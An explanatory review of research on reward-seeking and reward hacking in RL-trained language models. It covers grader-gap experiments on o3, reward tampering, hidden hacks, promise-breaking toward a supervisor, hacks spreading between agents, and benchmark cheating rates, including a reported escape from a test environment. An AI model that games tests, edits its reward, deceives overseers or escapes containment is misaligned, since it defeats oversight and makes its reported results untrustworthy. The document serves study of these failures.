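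The larger gap is that many useful patterns transfer between tasks. Another participant mentions arithmetic, and "work out what the user wants, and do it" would transfer about as widely as attention to the grader. These last two succeed equally often where the observed reward matches the intended one, so there is no reason in the model to expect one over the other. Attention to the grader has the advantage only where the two rewards differ. Variety in training is therefore a risk mainly when rewards are flawed, although a designer with hundreds of environments will rarely have a flawless reward function for each.

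The starting share depends on what a model learned before reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies this dependence and describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training reinforces patterns that are already common. The pull on p behaves this way because it is roughly proportional to p while p is small.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, replaces the toy model with a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can measure them and test arguments that could previously be made only in words. The paper tests the framework on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation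 favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

### Aiming at something near reward

When an action earns reward, the reward strengthens the computation behind the action, and that computation then influences what the system does after release. A system could aim at earning reward, at having its computation strengthened, or at influencing what happens after release, and behave identically in most of its training. Alex Mallen calls such systems "fitness-seekers" in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*.

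The classic reward-seeker wants a high reward for the current episode. A narrower kind cares only about the return on its present action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

`G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …`

When a language model gets one undiscounted reward at the end of an answer, every action in the answer has the same return, so the two kinds can't be distinguished. They can be distinguished when rewards arrive at several points. An "influence-seeker" aims to be the pattern that controls the released system, and will give up reward if that helps it survive.

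Quirks of the training method may favour stranger aims. Redwood Research mentions a system that aims for high reward relative to other attempts at the same question. Group Relative Policy Optimization would reinforce this aim if one attempt could sabotage another. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. If one of them made the other fail, its own advantage would rise from about +1.73 to about +2.65, even though its answer stayed the same.

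Training might produce fitness-seekers because they have a single goal that applies everywhere and need little extra reasoning. Redwood Research compares them with "schemers", which pursue reward only as a step towards some long-term goal. A schemer also has to reason that reward matters only because of that goal. This reasoning never changes its behavior during training, so it might disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. Training might also produce a collection of habits that together score well, which is the possibility closest to Turner's view. The essay says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

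The distinctions matter for detection. Developers could run what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They would truthfully offer a system full control of its own weights and training inside an isolated computer, then watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that cares only about reward in the current episode should take the offer, even if it knows that its developers will then refuse to release it. An influence-seeker would refuse because accepting would prevent its release. A well-behaved system would also refuse, so a refusal proves little. Even a reward-seeker might refuse if it suspects that its developers will interrupt the episode and train against what it did.

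According to a contributor to the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, many of those who first read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model late in its training thought it was "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and found it less worrying for that reason. Such a system would probably reveal its aim, but Redwood Research points out that developers who notice the problem may keep training until they stop noticing it. That could teach a reward-seeker to distrust honest tests, or leave an influence-seeker in its place. A developer who refuses to train against the warning signs may keep seeing them while competitors release their systems.

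### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Many of these arguments depend on whether models attend to reward at all, which researchers can try to find out by reading the models' reasoning. Højmark and colleagues give an example from a late o3 checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data beside the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

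Such reasoning is suggestive, but models can act on beliefs that they don't write down, and what they write often doesn't determine what they do. Telling a model in the prompt what its grader likes isn't a good test either. Some models recognized that they were being tested. One said that it should side with the user because graders would reward that, which is a reward-seeker's reason for acting as an obedient model would.

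Højmark and colleagues therefore define reward-seeking as the extent to which changing a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards changes its behaviour. They change those beliefs by training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, written as though some claim were true. The documents describe only what the grader or someone else prefers, and never show an AI model acting on those preferences, since the model being trained might copy the behaviour.

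At first the researchers gave each model one new belief, and this failed. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. A model that learns that its grader likes comprehensions may use more of them to please the grader, or because it concludes that users like them too. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, then read documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law and started writing comprehensions.

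The remedy is to set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The difference in behaviour is the grader gap:

`grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when users prefer them`

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 40 percent, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that aimed only to please users would have a negative gap, and one that aimed to please neither users nor the grader would have a gap near zero. Any general effect of reading about comprehensions should cancel out, because both copies read about them equally often.

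The researchers used three choices of style that don't affect whether a program works: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law, which served as a control because a model has little reason to care about it. Each belief about one authority needed about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads), so each copy, which was given two beliefs, trained on about 20 million.

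### The grader gap during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a run that trained o3 only for capability, with no safety training. Højmark and colleagues retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions. They tested all 144 copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever authority the grader was compared with. Gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clearest on short Python problems and on a task in which the model makes a promise to a supervisor. It was smaller on a set of real programming exercises and a set of ethical dilemmas, where the change was uncertain or slightly negative for some authorities.

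Højmark and colleagues separately examined whether the rise occurred because later checkpoints were better at absorbing or remembering the documents. They found that neither this nor other explanations, such as longer reasoning, adequately accounted for it. The flat gaps between other authorities are weaker evidence against the memory explanation than they seem. A model that cared equally about users and the leadership would have a gap near zero between them however well it remembered what each preferred, while better memory would magnify any preference for the grader that it had from the start.

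Because the choice of quotation mark is harmless, the researchers also tested a choice that matters. The new documents described situations in which a restriction blocks a task. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, these demands were reversed. In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool it needed to complete its task.

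| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint usually broke its promise when it believed that its developers favored honesty and its grader didn't. When it believed that its grader favored honesty and its developers didn't, it usually kept its promise. In one transcript, the model recalls that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasons that the grader runs unit tests, which will fail unless it finishes the task, and goes on to make the promise and break it.

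Percentage points can be misleading when rates are close to 0 or 100, so the researchers compared log-odds for the style choices. In log-odds, the gap in the promise test is about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and about 4.2 for the late one, so the difference is just as clear. The gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one in a second test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

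The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at a rate near 87 percent before it read any of the documents, so it didn't learn to do so from them. Documents saying that the grader wanted the task done left that rate about the same, while documents saying that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, and the researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty was itself partly responsible. That effect would change the rates under the two sets more than the difference between them.

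The results suggest that a reward-seeking model's honesty could depend on its beliefs about who is checking. It might pass every honesty test because it expects tests to reward honesty, but behave differently when it thinks that nobody is grading or that the grader rewards something else. More training against dishonesty might only make its beliefs about what graders reward more accurate.

### Models with known aims

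A gap is informative only if it reflects what a model pursues. Højmark and colleagues checked this with three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the gaps matched the authority the version was trained to please in every case. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap against users on comprehensions was 81 points.

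On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, contrary to its training. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to the model than to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and this version had learned its new aim less thoroughly than the other versions had. Its gaps did move towards users compared with the original. This defence is reasonable, but it means the sign of a single gap is less reliable than a change in the gap between two versions of the same model.

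A harder check used two open models that the researchers had not trained themselves. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning on programming problems that the models could "solve" by editing the test files, and both learned to do so. On comprehensions, averaged over the three opposing authorities, the grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly.

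Neither model had practised changing its coding style to please a grader, and the new documents never mentioned editing tests. Training on one kind of tampering therefore seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, points out that a model could instead learn to reward hack without seeking reward, by using a fixed trick such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without ever considering what earns reward. A reward-seeker can also behave well, as long as it believes that good behaviour scores best.

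### How far the grader gap reaches

The evidence that the gap grows during ordinary training comes from one run of one family of models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning.

The failed replication in Olmo has at least two possible explanations. Olmo's training may not have pushed it towards satisfying its graders, which would fit the toy model if the training was less varied or its rewards were harder to exploit. Or Olmo may not have adopted the new beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to make the method reliable, and they warn that when a new model shows no gap, it is hard to know whether the model or the recipe is responsible.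 Even in their experiments, models often failed to recall the new information during more complex tasks. The failed replication is still a good reason not to assume that reinforcement learning generally produces the rise seen in o3.

Most of the tasks were also short, unlike the long projects on which a reward-seeking system could do serious damage. Retraining on invented documents might have changed the models in unintended ways. The method compares only the authorities that the researchers chose, and a model's behavior may depend more on something they left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models.

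Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence that doesn't depend on invented documents, from Anthropic's reports on two of its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, researchers found an internal representation of the grader. Suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. So at least part of that model's reward depended on representing its grader, which a table of memorized actions would not need to do.

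None of this shows that a model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both a model that values the grader's approval in itself and one that wants approval to protect some other goal. Redwood Research adds another possibility, a model that sees itself as a helpful assistant but has learned in training to believe that users want whatever earns reward. Such a model would have a large grader gap, but it might behave better if someone convinced it that the user wanted something else.

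A model with a large gap might also have no interest in tampering. In the discussion of *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, one participant doubts that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could, and thinks it wants to "solve the task" only in certain kinds of coding work. On this reading, the evidence counts against pure reward optimizers but suggests that reinforcement learning could turn sufficiently capable systems into fitness-seekers, at least in part. The grader-gap experiments can't settle this, because they changed what models believed about the grader's preferences without offering them control of the reward. The closest evidence is from separate tests by Højmark and colleagues, in which o3 checkpoints searched for the grader or opened its script in up to a third of attempts. But a model that reads the script may do so only to learn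 how to pass.

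## What trained systems do when their scoring can be exploited

Researchers can observe what a trained system does when its reward process has a flaw, whatever the system aims at, and this is often how they find the flaw. In many of the cases that Dharna and colleagues collected, a team saw scores rise and learned only later what the system was doing.

### Discoveries and loopholes from the same search

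Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues wanted a varied collection of prompts that make language models give unsafe responses. Their program kept an archive of promising prompts, altered them, and saved the versions whose responses a second model scored as most likely to be unsafe. The search found prompts so unusual that they caused errors in the second model too. It began to classify safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled up with prompts that didn't work. The team switched to a judge that compared responses instead of scoring them, which was harder to exploit.

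Jakob Foerster describes a case in which the score was sound but the environment had a flaw. His team was training agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II, and their rewards rose as expected. But the agents had learned to leave the area in which they controlled their armies. The game's built-in computer player, which was fairly good at winning, then took control of the armies.

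Simulated walking robots usually have to start again when the torso drops too low. Sumeet Batra and colleagues deliberately dropped this rule and had a program search for as many different ways of walking as it could find, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that the robot couldn't move with its feet almost always in the air, but the program found a way of moving in which the robot fell over immediately and pushed itself along on its hips.

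It is hard to say whether the robot found a loophole or a new way to move, since the program's job was to find movements that nobody had thought of. Dharna and colleagues argue that discovery and exploitation come from the same process. A search keeps whatever scores well, whether it is an insight or a loophole. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them, found both. On the cap set problem, which asks how many points a high-dimensional grid can hold with no three in a line, it produced the largest improvement in the lower bound in 20 years. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, recalls that it also found the stored correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match.

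A more capable search may find more exploits as well as more intended solutions. One NetHack agent succeeded an unprecedented 40 percent of the time at a task that required it to reach a character deep in the dungeon. It did so by staying on the first level, eating something that caused hallucinations, and waiting until a nearby monster looked like the character. Earlier methods had never found this exploit.

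But skill can also make an exploit less worthwhile. Some Minecraft agents learned to make an item appear in their inventory without crafting it, and so earned the reward for it. An agent that had first learned the opening minutes of the game from human players didn't do this. The exploit would have reduced its reward in the long run, because a fake tool can't be used to get the more valuable items that come later. Dharna and colleagues chose cases for being surprising, so their collection shows that many kinds of search find exploits, but not how often.

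### From flattery to rewriting the reward

Each of these systems found an exploit in one environment. A language model trained on many tasks might learn to exploit the scoring in one task and then do the same in others, and it might progress from minor exploits to serious ones.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits. In the first task, the model earned reward by agreeing with users' political views. Later tasks rewarded it for flattery and for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers used the final task, where the model could edit the code that calculated its own reward, only for testing.

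The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 runs, or about 0.14 percent. In seven of those runs, it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 runs. After further training to stop exploiting the lower steps, the first model tampered with its reward less often but didn't stop entirely.

A tampering rate of 1 in 730 might be negligible for a model in ordinary use, but it matters more during training. At that rate, a run with a million attempts would include about 1,400 cases of tampering, and if each earned a high reward, training would make further tampering more likely. The experiment did not test whether this happens, and few developers would deliberately build a series of tasks that leads from mild exploits to more serious ones. The experiment does show that a model can extend what it learned from mild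 exploits to tampering, which it had never practised.

### From cheating on code to other misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its production models. They chose environments with known weaknesses and told the model about possible exploits, either in its prompt or through documents in its earlier training. Once the model had learned to use the exploits, it also behaved worse in evaluations unrelated to getting code to pass tests, where it reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool in 12 percent of runs.

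After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in conversations like those it had practised on but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that exploits were acceptable in that setting helped more. It used them just as much, but most of the broader misconduct disappeared. So the spread seems to depend on how the model interprets its own cheating, and a model can learn an exploit without becoming worse in other ways. Anthropic researchers reported in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat in training had again gone on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

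*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, suggests a more limited spread. Its experiments used four games, each with a different loophole, and models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. In one game, they behaved safely only in situations that looked like tests. In the other three, they copied text to score better on an automatic metric, claimed too often that their answers were correct, or changed a score field they could access.

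These strategies sometimes transferred to other tasks, but only in "structured but limited ways". They also passed from a capable model to others trained on its answers. In several cases, a strategy was harder to remove from a model that had learned it through reinforcement learning than from one that had copied it.

As the models learned to exploit the games, their ordinary performance scores sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer who watched only those scores would not have noticed the exploitation.

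### Exploits that pass between agents

Models can also pick up exploits without training, by reading each other's work. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first produced models that cheat. They trained four small open models on hard programming problems, using a test program with three known weaknesses, and checked the results with a stricter program that lacked them. All four learned to write code that passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones.

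Telling the models not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it. When asked, one model could still identify the exploits as reward hacking, but it described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking. The models' written reasoning didn't reliably reveal the cheating either. When the models had learned about the exploits from documents, two of the four hid or disguised almost all of their hacks in that reasoning.

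Hu and colleagues then gave programs by two of these models to other coding agents as reference material for different problems. One model's exploit used a configuration file that changed how the tests reported their results. After seeing ten of that model's programs, Claude Opus 4.7 used the exploit in 84.9 percent of its own programs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5 percent. The rate was 17.4 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4 percent for GPT-5.5. The other model's exploit ended the tests early and spread much less, with a rate of 18.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

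Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file spread more because it looks like a normal part of a test set-up. Some agents may therefore have copied it without understanding what it did, which would be carelessness more than a sign that they were pursuing the score. Low copying rates can also have different causes. Most of the weaker agents rarely copied either exploit, perhaps because they couldn't recognize it or make it work. GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer, so its low rate probably reflects its training.

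In another experiment, each agent in a chain learned from the previous agent's programs that passed the weak tests. Across all problems, honest solutions gradually replaced the hacks, but on hard problems the hacks often persisted after the original cheating model had left the chain. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one exploit became more common along the chain, and the code included more frequent and more persuasive justifications for it.

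Easy and hard problems differ because the programs that pass are the ones passed on, and more of those are hacks when honest solutions are rare. Suppose 10 percent of attempts use a hack that always passes. Hacks make up one in nine of the passing programs on an easy problem where another 80 percent of attempts are honest solutions, but half on a hard problem where only 10 percent are. Any system that learns from its own successes has this problem, and it is worst at the limit of the system's ability, where the system has the most to learn.

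### Programs that pass the visible tests

In all of these experiments, the cheating is in an identifiable line of code, but a large program can pass its tests and still be badly wrong without containing any such line. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000.

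For each task, an agent gets a written specification and some visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The measure is

`gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests`

Both strong and weak models passed nearly all of the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden test scores also grew with task size, rising by about 27 percentage points at the 90th percentile of runs for every tenfold increase in program length. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

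The clearest exploit was a "compiler" that didn't compile anything. An agent worked out the correct outputs for the visible test programs in advance and stored them in a table of about 2,900 lines. The fake compiler passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent selected the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests.

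Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Agents much more often built each feature separately, so the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, because the agent's score on the visible tests overstates what its program can do.

Calling every gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking stretches the term. Even an honest programmer would have a gap when each hidden test uses several features and each visible test uses only one. If each feature works 95 percent of the time and a hidden test needs four of them, the program will pass about 81 percent of the hidden tests, for a gap of about 14 points. Zhao and colleagues found a gap of 14.5 points in a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision and that nobody had optimized for their visible tests.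 The compiler handled valid programs well but failed to reject many invalid ones, because the separate test suite that guided its development never checked for that. A small gap can also mislead, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. The gap is therefore a good measure of how far visible tests overstate a program's quality, but a poor measure of how often agents cheat.

Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap for one database from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points for the C compiler. Letting the agents search longer didn't close the gap and sometimes widened it.

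An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues reprint in an appendix, looked at agents that repeatedly revise a program to raise its score. In 43 KernelBench tasks, the agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. They could see how fast each program ran by itself, but the real aim was to speed up the training of a whole model that used it. In 73.8 percent of the optimizations, the visible score improved and the real one did not. In ten ALE-Bench problems, such as scheduling and packing, the agents could see their results on only some of the test cases, and the figure was 46.8 percent.

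The problem grew with the number of revisions. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with an apparent gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. The researchers also had the agents review their own history for signs of hacking. Reviews after 15 percent of steps lowered the hacking rate on KernelBench from 78.5 to 61.5 percent, but reviews after 10 or 20 percent of steps did not lower it. This erratic pattern suggests that chance played a part. On ALE-Bench, a review after every large improvement raised the hacking rate from 44.1 to 64.8 percent.

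Some of these failures were probably legitimate attempts at improvement that didn't work. If a small program takes up 2 percent of the training time, making it twice as fast saves only 1 percent overall, and a little extra overhead elsewhere can cancel that. The study also counted a program as a hack if it improved the visible score but then failed to run in the full model. Whatever the cause, a system that improves itself by keeping whatever raises its score would keep the useless change and build the next one on top of it.

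### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs. At the high end, InternetUA lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, so rates can differ almost eightfold between models from the same company.

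Gray Swan's count includes more than attempts to fool a scorer. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. This shortcut was harmful, but it would be reward hacking in the sense used here only if it earned the agent a higher score.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity exercises with explicit limits and counted attempts to exceed them. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) also used cybersecurity exercises, but counted how many successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in data-analysis tasks, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave agents tasks that require tools.

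| Test | Models covered by the figure | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | 20 | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs |
| AISI | 4 | 9.1% to 14.1% of runs |
| Kouremetis | 22 | 37.1% of successful runs, overall |
| *BAITBENCH* | 7 | 57.1% of runs, overall |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Full set tested | 0% to 13.9% of runs |

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the AISI figures for each model. These figures are lower bounds because the automatic monitor could miss cases. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling rates from different tests. A model's cheating rate depends on how easy cheating is, what the testers count as cheating, and whether they divide by all runs or only the successful ones. In Kouremetis's tests, for example, models passed 41.5 percent of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating.

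Comparisons within a single test are more informative, and they suggest that training makes a large difference. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6 percent of runs, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9 percent, the highest rate of any model. *EvalSafetyGap* calls this result only suggestive because it covers one family of models and one set of tasks. Two Claude models in the same benchmark never cheated, although reinforcement learning is a standard part of training such models, so training by reward does not inevitably produce high rates of cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI also concluded that a model's tendency to cheat depends substantially on how its developers trained it, not just on its ability.

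Instructions work less reliably. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the *BAITBENCH* rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognized as invalid. Kouremetis had more success with a prompt that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, which cut the rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more with the instructions than without them.

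Low rates of exploitation also call for some caution, because a model that notices it is being tested might behave better than usual. A reward-seeking model would do this if it expected graders to reward honesty. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every coding model it tested tried to exploit its scoring, even after the researchers had closed off known weaknesses. Some of the models realized they were in a benchmark while they were trying to exploit it.

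A cheating rate also doesn't measure how serious each case is. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. In a table of cheating rates, a run like that counts the same as one in which an agent looks up a published solution.

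## Systems that set their own tasks and mark their own work

Many of the models in these tests cheated on checks that people had written. Some training methods do without such checks and have the model mark its own answers or invent the problems it practises on. Developers use these methods because correct answers are expensive to collect and, in some fields, models are becoming so capable that few people can supply them. But a model that produces its own score, or chooses what the score depends on, has new ways to raise it.

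### Counting votes instead of checking answers

A majority-vote reward doesn't require knowing the correct answers to the training questions. The model answers each question many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct, giving a reward of 1 to attempts that gave it and 0 to the others. The method relies on the fact that attempts that agree are more likely to be right.

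Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each problem. At its best, voting roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on held-out problems. On two of the sets, it did about as well as training on the true answers. On DAPO, a difficult set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The peak was about three quarters of the accuracy that training on the true answers eventually reached.

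The voting reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This reward gaming earns the maximum reward because all the attempts agree.

Voting can also fail less noticeably, on a single question. Suppose 50 percent of a model's attempts give the same wrong answer, 30 percent give the right answer, and 20 percent give various other answers. In ten typical attempts, the five with the most common answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so Group Relative Policy Optimization gives those five wrong attempts an advantage of +1 and the other five, including the three right ones, an advantage of −1.

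He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. In their model, training also penalizes the system for moving away from its previous version, and β is the strength of the penalty. Let p be the winning answer's share of the attempts. If training adapted fully to one vote, the new share would be

`p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)`

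This multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). A real update raises them by a smaller factor. The table assumes that each update doubles the odds and leaves the proportions among the other answers unchanged.

| Updates | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 20% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 5 | 97% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

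He and colleagues prove that if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update increases its share, that share approaches 100 percent. If the right answer had started with 50 percent, the same process would have increased its share. In a related test, they trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. The model's preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training didn't change whether it was correct.

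### How confidence rewards collapse

Some rewards replace the majority vote with a measure of the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. A study by He and colleagues compared four of these rewards with majority voting on the same 1.7-billion-parameter model, after tuning each one separately. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them, but the models failed in different ways.

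| Reward | What raises it | How the model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement among final answers | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities that are far from equal | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Probability of the whole answer | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Low entropy (two versions) | Low average uncertainty per token | Repetitive text |

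The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of about 0.35 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003. Entropy measures uncertainty, and a model can lower its average entropy per token by adding text that is easy to predict. If 100 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 1, adding 100 tokens that repeat a phrase, with an entropy of 0.02 each, lowers the average to 0.51.

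Better settings only delayed the collapse. With the most stable combination that He and colleagues found, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on science questions by majority vote, rewarding answers that matched the most common answer among the model's own attempts. Its scores improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846 it was answering 0 to every question. Asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to make a solution of a certain strength, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both attempts got the full reward because all the other attempts at those questions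 had also ended in 0. The model could evidently still solve these problems but had learned to ignore its solutions.

In the same experiments, only models with extra training in mathematics benefited from voting in the long run, and the self-certainty reward failed in every setting. Rahman and colleagues got a Llama model to benefit from voting by first training it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 worked solutions with correct final answers. Although the voting used no correct answers, the model had already trained on many.

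Collapse also depends on the number of problems. In runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but consistently saw it with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the attempts at each problem soon all agree, so they all get the same reward and the model has nothing left to learn from. They suggest that when new problems keep arriving, as they do in a large set, the model can easily make its attempts agree by giving every problem the same answer. Voting may therefore be safer for adapting a finished model to a few dozen problems than for long training.

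There are three remedies in Shafayat and colleagues' paper, and they need different amounts of outside information:

- Developers can stop training when accuracy peaks on a few problems with known answers. One percent of DAPO, or about 170 problems, was enough to find the peak.
- They can collect the votes once, from the original model, and keep those answers as fixed labels. The model then can't change the target by agreeing with itself. This requires no true answers, but the labels never improve.
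- They can train on only the easiest third of the problems, which considerably delayed the collapse. Choosing the problems on which the votes were most lopsided worked without any true answers.

Gains can stop even without a collapse. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in repeated rounds on problems it had labelled itself. Its score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 percent by the third round, but further rounds improved it little or made it worse.

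### Why wrong votes can still help

The example with a 50 percent wrong answer considers a single question. In practice, each training update combines many questions and changes parameters that they all share. He et al. saw a sign that this matters when they trained a model on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong. The model became more confident in those wrong answers but did better on other problems.

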